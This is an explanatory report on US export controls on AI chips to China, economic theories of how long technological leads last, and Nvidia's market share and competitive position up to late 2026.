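# How Long Leadership in AI Lasts, and Whether Export Controls Keep Their Effect

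## Chips, models and the rules on exporting them

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about which foreign buyers may have the processors that run artificial intelligence. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing Chinese military use of AI. The rules are difficult to write because the chips change so fast. In 2022 Washington barred the sale to China of Nvidia's H100, then the industry's leading AI chip. Three years later President Trump agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a version of the same design with more memory. By then Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation. How effective such a restriction remains after some years depends on how long a lead in chips, or in the AI models that run on them, tends to last.

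### Chips, memory and models

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, nearly all of which is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the multiplications are independent, so a chip that does thousands at a time is faster than a general-purpose processor that does a few very quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw 3D games, turned out to suit this work, and Nvidia's GPUs became the standard AI chip. Google's TPUs and the Ascend line from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment company, are AI chips that did not develop from graphics processors.

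Chip designers gain speed by using shorter numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. American rules account for this by scoring a chip on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, which is the limit the US government set in 2022. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

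A fast processor is held back if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. Nvidia first used it in 2016, and the memory bandwidth of its best GPUs rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second in one generation. Memory bandwidth has still grown more slowly than computing speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted growth curves to the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released over almost two decades. They found that peak 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.4 years.

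A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. A newer node packs transistors more densely, so a chip of the same size does more work. A manufacturer stuck on an old node is therefore at a disadvantage even if its designers are good. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in an October 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that Huawei was probably stuck at 7 nanometres and had therefore lost one of the main ways to improve a chip.

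Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. McGuire's formula for it is chip quality times quantity, so up to a point, many mediocre chips can replace a smaller number of excellent ones. To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished parameters to produce answers, and the compute it takes grows with every user. A company short of chips can therefore train a good model and still be unable to serve it to many customers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) presumes that this is why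 the Chinese lab DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Some developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access through their own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, for instance, has published the weights of its V4-Pro model. The Chinese state outlet Global Times reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) that open-source software lists support for running V4-Pro on several Huawei chips. Chip controls cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, though running them still requires chips.

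### Who makes what

No single country makes AI chips on its own. Nvidia, in California, designs its GPUs and accounts for over 90% of sales of GPUs for data centres, but it has no chip factories and relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Each machine weighs about 165 tons and costs more than $100 million, and only a handful of companies have bought any. Most of the other advanced chipmaking tools come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

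Korean companies hold most of the memory market. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), Korea's Samsung and SK hynix earned 38% and 29% of DRAM revenue from July to September 2026, Micron of the United States earned 21%, and China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) earned 9%.

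China has its own chip supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT supplies memory, but it lacks EUV machines. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received its first in 2019 if the United States had not spent the previous year urging the Dutch government to stop the sale.

Chipmaking machines are also easier to police than chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the machines are heavy, come in small quantities and need expert installation and maintenance, whereas factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them inside other goods.

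### What an export control is

An export control requires sellers to get a licence before selling something abroad. It need not be a ban, because the government can grant the licence, and much depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, an applicant who meets the conditions has a real chance of approval.

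In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires export licences based on the product, destination, user or use. Its first package of controls on AI chips, announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), used all four criteria. BIS added high-performance chips to its list of controlled products and required a licence to export them to China. It tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign buyers. It also required a licence for anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer, or for a Chinese factory making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below.

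American rules also cover goods that never enter the United States, if their makers used certain American technology to produce them. Without this provision the controls would have little effect, because so much of the supply chain is in Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands. BIS does enforce it. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for shipping sensors and software, produced outside the United States, to Huawei without a licence (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026).

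The main American decisions on AI chips, in order:

- October 2022: BIS required licences for selling China chips above a set performance limit, along with the equipment to make advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the technical criteria to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted to the earlier ones and, as it announced in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever in the world they buy.
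- December 2024: BIS put HBM under control, calling it critical to both training and running models at scale in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).
- January 2025: the Biden administration published a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which the Trump administration, days before it was to take effect in May, said it would not enforce, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* recounts.
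- April to July 2025: Washington first told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and then said it would grant one, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).
- December 2025: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
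- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to remote access, the renting of computing power from chips located in another country, and, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported, formally rescinded the worldwide rule of January 2025.

None of these versions lasted much more than a year, and some changes tightened the rules while others loosened them. Any judgement of whether the controls worked therefore has to specify which version. An American licence also does not guarantee a sale. After Washington relented on the H20, Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it, and by December 2026 China had in effect blocked imports of the H200 too, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

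The aims of the controls can also conflict. BIS said the 2024 package was meant mainly to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its effort to build an independent chip industry. Refusing to sell finished chips helps with the first aim but may hurt the second, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have less of this problem because they also hold back Huawei's suppliers, at least until Chinese toolmakers catch up.

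### Leads in time and leads in performance

"Leadership" can refer to a product, a firm or a country, and the answers often differ. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU in 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 16-bit arithmetic, so AMD had the leading product on that measure. Nvidia remained the leading firm by a wide margin, which they attribute in large part to CUDA, the software that most AI developers already use with Nvidia's chips. Both companies are American, so the change in leading product did not affect the United States' position.

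Any measure of a country's lead also has to account for quantity, and the lead varies from one step of the supply chain to the next. Late in 2026 the Hindustan Times put China's model-makers only about six months behind their American counterparts. Its article *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* put China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, though that is a journalist's judgement with no stated method.

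Those figures are time gaps, meaning how many months or years ago the leader was where the follower is now. The other measure is the performance gap, the leader's performance divided by the follower's at the same date. In memory, for example, CXMT has begun producing HBM3, which Korean suppliers started shipping in 2022, so the time gap is about four years. The gap is somewhat longer in practice because only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable so far.

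If the leader improves at a steady rate, one measure converts into the other. Suppose the leader's performance doubles every *D* years. A follower who is *g* years behind has the performance the leader had *g* years ago, and since then the leader has doubled *g*/*D* times. So:

performance gap = 2^(time gap / doubling time)

At the 1.43-year doubling time for Nvidia's chips, a four-year lag leaves a follower behind by a factor of 2^(4/1.43), or about seven. The same lag produces a much smaller gap where progress is slower, as with memory bandwidth.

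| Time gap | Performance gap in 16-bit arithmetic (doubling every 1.43 years) | Performance gap in memory bandwidth (doubling every 3.4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 1 year | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 2 years | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| 4 years | 7.0× | 2.3× |

A follower who stays exactly four years behind is improving as fast as the leader, so the ratio between them stays the same. The follower can be improving very quickly even if the gap stays sevenfold.

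The result depends heavily on how fast chip performance is assumed to grow. The research group Epoch AI found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year across 170 devices of many kinds, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% for Nvidia's data-centre chips. At Epoch's rate, the gap after four years is only 3.4×. The Nvidia figure seems better for judging export controls, since a restricted buyer would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips.

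Real chips also stray from the trend. In December 2025, AFP put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, which the formula converts to a gap of 2.1×. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated a gap of 3.54× between the H200 and the B300, Nvidia's top chip of that year. Most of the discrepancy arises because TPP takes a chip's best score at any bit length, and the B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the gap shrinks to about 2.3×. The formula is good enough only for rough comparisons of chips. It hardly works for models, because there is no agreed unit of model performance to put into it, so most comparisons of models use time gaps.

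### The disagreement

Analysts disagree about how the effect of these controls changes over time. Some think it grows. Chris Miller wrote in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* in December 2026 that the constraints on Chinese firms were about to get worse, and an article in The Wire China argued more generally that the limits are cumulative and need time to take effect. CSIS sees little more than a delay, calling the controls "at best a short-term palliative". Others suspect that the controls speed up China's progress. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that Chinese engineers had learned to do more with less, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, has warned that they will help China's chip industry to rise.

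## Why some leads last and others do not

How long an export control keeps its effect depends partly on how long the lead would have lasted without it. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied how long leads last. Most have asked why some pioneering companies hold a market for decades while others lose it within a few years, and a few have studied countries.

### What protects a pioneer

A company that enters a market first can stay ahead if something stops later entrants from copying it. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) popularised the term "first-mover advantage" and traced the advantage to three sources. The first company may learn sooner, which lowers its costs and gives it methods it can patent or keep secret. It may secure scarce inputs, such as the best sites or raw materials, before competitors bid for them. Its customers may also face switching costs,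 the time and money they lose by changing supplier. For example, developers who have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software face switching costs.

Lieberman and Montgomery doubt that a pioneer's learning advantage lasts long, because know-how spreads through staff who change jobs, published research and reverse engineering. Their *First-mover/pioneer strategies* cites research from the early 1980s by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they had copied 60% of such innovations within four years. Followers also save money by waiting, because the pioneer pays to educate buyers and to find out which designs work.

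Studies of how often pioneers succeed have reached very different results. According to Strategic Management Insight's *First Mover Advantage Explained*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that 47% of first movers failed and that their market share averaged 10%. Early market leaders, which had not necessarily entered first, failed only 8% of the time and averaged 28%. A 1997 review found support for a first-mover advantage in 54 of 66 statistical tests. Sampling probably explains some of the difference. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that many early samples of "pioneers" were full of followers that had entered after the real pioneer failed. Leaving out the failed companies makes being first look much safer than it was.

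### The pace of technology and of the market

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla thought the results conflicted because the studies mixed very different industries. In a 2005 article for managers, based on more than 30 cases, they argued that whether a pioneer's protection holds depends largely on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows, both of which are outside the firm's control. In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) developed this into a formal argument about each kind of protection.

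Fast technical change makes the pioneer's experience less valuable, since much of it concerns a product that nobody wants any more. Fast market growth weakens the hold that switching costs give. If the number of customers doubles in a year, half of the customers at the end of it have no previous supplier to leave. Growth also makes it harder to corner the inputs, because new ones keep becoming available. That gives four cases:

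- **Slow technology, slow market.** The pioneer has the best chance here, even without great resources. 3M brought out Scotch tape in the 1930s and made no major change to it for about 30 years, which gave the company time to build up production and gave rivals little chance to offer something better.
- **Slow technology, fast market.** A pioneer can last if it is big enough to keep up with demand. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 using mature technology, and ten years later it still had about 48% of a market that had grown to tens of millions of units.
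- **Fast technology, slow market.** Early entrants lose money for years while newcomers keep arriving with better versions. Strategic Management Insight gives the example of facial recognition for boarding aircraft: the technology has moved quickly, but airlines may not find it worth the privacy problems.
- **Fast technology, fast market.** Lasting leads are rare. Netscape took 75% of the web-browser market within four months of its launch in October 1994. Microsoft then gave its own browser away to Windows users and ended Netscape's dominance within about five years.

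A short lead can still be worth having. Netscape's owners did well because AOL agreed to buy the company for $10 billion. AI chips also belong in the last group, so Nvidia's long dominance is an exception that needs explaining.

Examples picked to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, but researchers have also tested parts of this one on whole industries. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, followed 65 mobile-phone operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, when the industry moved from second- to third-generation networks. The change of technology reduced the market share and profitability of the operators that had entered first. Fast market growth also reduced their share. Lanzolla was testing his own theory, but Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry Timing Strategies*, cite several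 studies by others with similar results.

However, firms do not all start equal when a new generation of technology arrives. *Swift and Smart* (Franco, Sarkar and colleagues, 2009) studied makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997, a period with several generations of drive. Established firms were as likely as newcomers to pioneer a new generation. Pioneers that kept up with the best technology survived longer than other firms, while technically weak pioneers did worse than firms that entered late or stayed out.

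Samsung has done something similar in memory chips. It was the first to enter one generation of DRAM after another, earned high profits while it had little competition, and spent them on getting to the next generation first. A seemingly long lead in a fast-changing industry may be a series of short ones, each of which the leader has to win.

### Incumbents and challengers

Whether a leader keeps its lead depends on how much it is willing to spend. Economists have disagreed about whether incumbents or challengers have more reason to invest. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will outspend a challenger. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares their model to an auction in which the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent.

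Suppose the incumbent earns 100 a year from its present product and would earn 120 if it patented an improved one. If a challenger gets the patent instead, the two firms compete, and the challenger earns 50 while the incumbent's profit falls to 40. The challenger will pay up to 50 a year for the research. The incumbent will pay up to 80, the difference between 120 and 40. The incumbent wins because competition would reduce the industry's profit by 30 a year, and only the incumbent can prevent that loss.

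Jennifer Reinganum replied that research spending cannot guarantee an invention. In her model, more spending raises a firm's annual success rate. A firm with a 20% rate has about an 18% chance of succeeding within one year and a 63% chance within five. She also considered a radical innovation, which makes the old product unsellable, so a successful challenger would earn the whole 120 and the incumbent would earn nothing.

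The incumbent now has a reason to hold back, because it keeps earning 100 a year until somebody succeeds. If the challengers are far from success, inventing the new product gains the incumbent only an extra 20 a year, compared with 120 for a challenger. If a challenger is about to succeed, the incumbent's gain rises towards 120 but never exceeds it. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and will get the patent less than half the time. Reinganum (1985), in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, extended the model to a series of inventions, where each winner has a monopoly only until the next, better product arrives.

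The two sides therefore differ on whether outspending everyone guarantees the invention. The size of the innovation matters too, as the combinations show:

| | Old product can still compete | Old product becomes unsellable |
|---|---|---|
| Highest spender is certain to succeed | Incumbent spends more | Both will spend the same |
| Spending only improves the odds | Either may spend more | Challenger spends more |

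Gilbert notes that even when innovation is uncertain, the incumbent can easily invest at more than twice the challenger's rate if the old product is a close substitute for the new one. So uncertainty is not enough to overturn a leader when each product is only a little better than the last.

Incumbents should probably be safer in chips than in language models, because progress in chips has been easier to predict. For decades, engineers could forecast it from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a firm that paid for the next generation knew roughly what it would get. However, predictable progress also gives challengers a clear target.

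In both models, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, not on its past research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors, takes past research into account. If the outcome is predictable, even a tiny lead can be decisive, because the follower knows that the leader can always stay in front, so it gives up. The leader can then take its time. The follower competes only if it has some way of jumping ahead.

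The follower has better prospects in later simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert describes. If each extra year of experience adds less than the one before, the leader tends to ease off and rely on what it already knows, while the follower spends more to catch up. That assumption seems more realistic for a large country, which may keep investing for military reasons long after a private company would have given up.

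### How long leaders last by chance

A leader can also stay on top for decades without any special advantage. If a firm's market share is 20 percentage points above its nearest rival's, and the gap widens or narrows at random each year, typically by about 4 points, the firm has about a 70% chance of staying ahead for the next 23 years. If the yearly changes are typically 8 points, the chance drops to about 40%, so bigger shocks shorten leads even when no firm has an advantage. Long leadership on its own therefore does not prove that early entry or clever management protects the leader.

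Sutton's *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007) addresses this problem with data on 45 Japanese industries over 23 years. Sutton first measured how the size of yearly changes in a firm's market share depends on the share it already has. This gave him a benchmark in which next year's change depends on the firm's current share and not on how it reached that share. He then tested how long leaders take to first lose their position, which he calls the "first passage time" in an earlier working paper. If real leaders last longer than the benchmark predicts, something beyond size and luck is keeping them in the lead.

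He found that leaders did last longer in at least some of the industries. He calls this a "Chandlerian" bias, after the business historian Alfred Chandler, who argued that firms that invested heavily early could dominate their industries for generations. The result is modest, because chance may be enough to explain what happened in many of the other industries.

Kato and Honjo (2009) found in *The persistence of market leadership* that Japanese manufacturers that led their markets in 1975 kept the lead for another 20 years on average. Leads lasted longer in capital-intensive industries and in those where the law allowed cartels. Chipmaking is capital-intensive, but the average covers a wide range of manufacturing, much of it with technology that changes more slowly, so it would be a mistake to expect a lead in AI chips to last 20 years.

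### When the leader is a country

Knowledge crosses borders through many firms at once, and countries do not bid for a single patent. Paul Krugman modelled this with two regions in a 1979 paper, *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*. The North invents all new goods. The South can make a good only after its firms have learned how, and production then moves there because wages are lower. The North's higher wages depend on the goods that only it can make.

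Let *i* be the number of new goods invented each year as a fraction of all existing goods, and let *t* be the fraction of the leader's exclusive goods that the follower learns to make each year. If there are *n* goods in all and the share that only the leader makes is *s*, then the leader has *sn* exclusive goods. Each year it gains *in* of them and loses *tsn*, so:

growth rate of exclusive goods = (*in* − *tsn*) / *sn* = *i*/*s* − *t*

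The total number of goods grows at rate *i*. The share stops changing when exclusive goods grow at the same rate as the total, which means *i*/*s* − *t* = *i*, or:

*s* = *i* / (*i* + *t*)

The share can settle without either side slowing down. The leader keeps inventing, the follower keeps catching up on older goods, and the two flows balance.

Suppose that both rates are 20% a year. The leader then has exclusive control of half of all goods. An export control that halves the rate of imitation lowers *t* to 10%, and the leader's share eventually rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. The share would reach about 54% after one year, 58% after two and 62% after four. On these assumptions, the American controls do need time to take effect, as some say, although most of the gain comes in the early years.

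The result also converts into the time gap, by asking how many years ago the leader's total range of goods was as large as the follower's is now. Halving *t* has quite different effects depending on the pace of innovation:

| Innovation rate *i* | Leader's exclusive share, *t* = 20% | Share, *t* = 10% | Time gap, *t* = 20% | Time gap, *t* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 33% | 4.5 years | 8.1 years |
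| 20% | 50% | 67% | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

The same control gives the leader more than three years in the slow industry and about nine months in the fast one. But the nine months matter more, because the fast industry changes so much in that time. The leader's range of goods goes from five times the follower's to nine times in the fast industry, and from 1.25 times to 1.5 times in the slow one. In the fast industry, someone could therefore call the control a failure based on the months of delay or a success based on the gap in capability.

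Krugman's model leaves out several things that matter for export controls. The share depends only on the ratio of the innovation rate *i* to the imitation rate *t*, so a control that halved imitation would achieve nothing if lost sales also halved the leader's innovation. The imitation rate is fixed, whereas a country under restrictions may respond by investing more in catching up. The follower in the model never invents anything, so it can narrow the gap but cannot overtake the leader.

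*Leapfrogging in International Competition*, a 1993 paper by Elise Brezis, Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, explains how a country can overtake the leader when a major new technology turns the leader's experience into a handicap. Experience normally keeps the leading country in front, because its firms get better at a technology by using it. For example, if a worker in the leading country costs 100 and makes 100 units with the old method, each unit costs 1. If a worker in the following country costs 50 but, lacking experience, would make only 40 units, each unit would cost 1.25, so the follower cannot compete.

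Now a new method appears, and any firm that adopts it starts at 60 units per worker. Making a unit this way would cost the leader's firms 1.67, so they sensibly stay with the old method. It would cost the follower's firms 0.83, so they switch. If the new method eventually reaches 200 units per worker, the follower's firms will have years of experience with it by the time the leader's firms regret not switching.

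In this model, one country overtakes another only when four conditions hold: wages differ greatly between them, a new technology looks worse at first to experienced producers, experience with the old technology is of little use in the new one, and the new technology has much more room for improvement. The model was meant for cases such as Britain overtaking the Netherlands in the eighteenth century. These conditions do not occur often, and wages are a much smaller part of the cost in a modern chip factory than they were in an eighteenth-century workshop.

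However, an export control can substitute for the wage difference. In the example, the follower's firms need a cost below 1 because they compete with the leader's product. If the leader's government blocks sales of that product in the follower's country, local firms can find customers at home even at a cost of 1.25. This applies both to a new method and to the old one, which they previously could not afford to learn.

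### What rapid change does to a lead

Rapid change helps the leader by making old goods lose value. At Nvidia's recent rate of improvement, its fastest data-centre chip today would be only 38% as fast as its newest one two years from now. A stockpile of chips therefore becomes outdated, unlike a stockpile of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Similarly, a follower that takes four years to copy a product ends up with a four-year-old product that buyers may no longer want.

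Rapid change helps entrants when it makes the leader's experience obsolete as well as its products. A new generation of chips that packs more transistors into the same kind of processor still uses nearly everything the leader has learned. A different way of computing might make that experience much less useful, and a Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips has less to lose by trying one. Nobody can forecast with much confidence when such a change will come. So even a fast, steady rate of improvement is a poor guide to how long a country's lead will last.

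## How fast leadership in AI chips changes

In AI chips the leading product changes every year or two, but the leading firm, Nvidia, has stayed the same. Nvidia's A100 went on sale in 2020 and was the company's main AI chip until late 2022. The H100 and H200 then brought in about 80% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Their successors, the Blackwell generation, began shipping in late 2024 and accounted for nearly 70% of that revenue by spring 2025. Before the end of 2025 an improved Blackwell chip, the B300, was outselling the original. *Nvidia beats, Taiwan wins* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the big cloud companies were moving their orders to the next generation, Vera Rubin.

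A chip that has lost the lead can stay in use for years. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts mentions of chips in AI research papers, projects about 15,300 mentions of the older A100 in 2026 and only about 900 of the whole Blackwell family.

### How fast the products improve

The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted to Nvidia's data-centre chips also cover price, power consumption and other specifications:

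| Specification | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit performance | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |

The 16-bit performance a buyer can get for a fixed budget doubles only every two years, because each generation of chips costs more than the last. The price data are incomplete, with no usable price for about a third of the chips.

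Nvidia says its chips became about 1,000 times better at AI arithmetic between 2016 and 2024, a trend called "Huang's law" after Jensen Huang. That figure compares 16-bit operations on the 2016 chip with 4-bit operations on the 2024 one, and the shorter numbers alone make a chip about four times as fast. It also assumes that the newer chip can skip half of the work because half of the numbers are zeros, which doubles the speed again. Neither change is easy to repeat, and numbers cannot get much shorter than 4 bits. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130 times. Some of that came from Tensor Cores, circuits for multiplying whole tables of numbers that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

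These are all peak figures from Nvidia's documents. Real programs seldom reach them, partly because a chip can run at its top clock speed only briefly before it overheats.

### Why a smaller gap moved few customers

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared the best data-centre chip that Nvidia, AMD and Intel each released every year from 2017. Thanks to its Tensor Core circuits, Nvidia's 2017 chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added similar circuits in 2020, and by 2025 it was slightly ahead. Intel's best chip of 2023 almost matched Nvidia's H100, but its 2024 chip was aimed at more general uses and fell far behind.

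Which company leads depends on the type of arithmetic. In 2025 Nvidia was still 7.15 times as fast as AMD at 32 bits, while AMD was 63 times as fast as Nvidia at 64 bits, which scientists need but AI developers mostly do not. Memory and power consumption were similar. When each chip was judged by its best score at any bit length, Nvidia usually led, but by a shrinking margin. They concluded that the remaining differences were too small to justify customers investing in other hardware and software.

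One reason Nvidia keeps its lead is CUDA, its toolkit of ready-made programs for common calculations. A developer who needs to multiply two huge tables can call a routine already tuned to Nvidia's chips. After a few years, a company's code may contain thousands of such calls. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, notes that switching is then a hassle even if a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. The company has to replace the routines, check that its models still give the right answers, and tune the new code to run at a decent speed. AMD and Intel offer their own toolkits, but outside software supports CUDA better, so new engineers have good reason to learn CUDA first. That gives other companies a reason to choose Nvidia.

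A small lead in AI chips can disappear before a customer finishes switching suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that one AI developer told JPMorgan it used to take six to twelve months to get its models running on AMD's chips. AMD's 12% advantage at 16 bits in 2025 equaled less than three months of progress at Nvidia's usual pace. A customer who switched for that 12% would have finished after Nvidia had caught up, and would have benefited only if AMD's next chip was also ahead.

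Limited supply also makes it hard for rivals to overtake Nvidia. A leading AI chip needs advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor to its stacks of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes packaging as a tighter bottleneck than making the processors. Nvidia has secured about 60% of TSMC's packaging capacity, Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their chips, has about 15%, and AMD has about 11%. If AMD brought out a far better chip tomorrow, it could still make only about one for every five of Nvidia's until TSMC expanded or changed its allocations. Nvidia protects its share by reserving capacity several quarters ahead. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* puts its supply commitments above $100 billion.

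The shortage hurts Nvidia as well. In August 2026, the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next financial year but said its customers' plans implied nearly 100%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia surpasses Wall Street forecasts in Q2 on strong AI chip demand*. Customers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to look elsewhere, even if they prefer CUDA.

Nvidia also now overhauls its designs every year, which makes it hard to overtake, because a newcomer has to beat a chip that Nvidia has not yet announced. Suppose a newcomer takes two years to build a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's current best. If Nvidia's best chip gets 62% faster each year, it will be 2.6 times as fast by then, and the newcomer's chip will launch at about three-quarters of the speed of Nvidia's.

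### What Nvidia's market share counts

Estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 range from 39% to 91%, mainly because they count different things. The most useful distinction is between chips sold on the market and all chips companies deploy, including those Google and Amazon have made for themselves.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* charts the compute that chip companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei, which sells mostly in China, 132,000. Nvidia's share was 65.5%, or 89% without Google and Amazon, whose chips at that time went almost entirely into their own data centres. That is probably why some articles put Nvidia's market share at two-thirds and others at 90%.

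Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of all compute shipped from April to June 2026 and Google for 25.4%, according to Epoch AI figures in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Nvidia's share | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI chips in research papers, 2026 | 91% | Air Street Press |
| "Accelerator market", with no definition | about 90% | Advisor Perspectives |
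| High-end data-centre chips, industry estimates | about 80% | Koh |
| All compute shipped, April to June 2026 | 62.5% | Hindustan Times |
| Future compute agreements with leading AI developers | 39% | NDTV Profit |

The fall in Nvidia's share from 65.5% to 62.5% may not mean much. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though it is most confident about Nvidia. A firm can also lose share while growing quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace continued, Nvidia shipped about 50% more compute in the spring of 2026 than two quarters earlier, despite its smaller share.

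The 39% is more worrying for Nvidia, because JPMorgan put the same share at more than 80% for 2023 to 2025. Air Street Press's list of contracts that state their size in gigawatts shows a similar pattern. OpenAI has signed for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 of other chips, and Anthropic for 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 of other chips. But most of this capacity does not exist yet, and 10 of OpenAI's 16 gigawatts of other chips depend on a custom design that Broadcom has not yet shipped in volume.

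The JPMorgan analysis came out in November 2026, the month Huang resigned as chief executive. In Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026), Chris Miller warned that Nvidia's share, which had been slipping for about a year, could slip further. Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reported that the board gave Huang the job back on 23 November, so his brief absence did not show how much Nvidia's lead depends on him.

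### Customers that build their own chips

Google has gone further than any other customer in replacing Nvidia's chips with its own. It has designed seven generations of TPU with Broadcom since 2014, mainly for its own use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the end of 2025 Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and TPUs provided almost 4 million of that. The other large cloud companies still relied on Nvidia for most of their compute.

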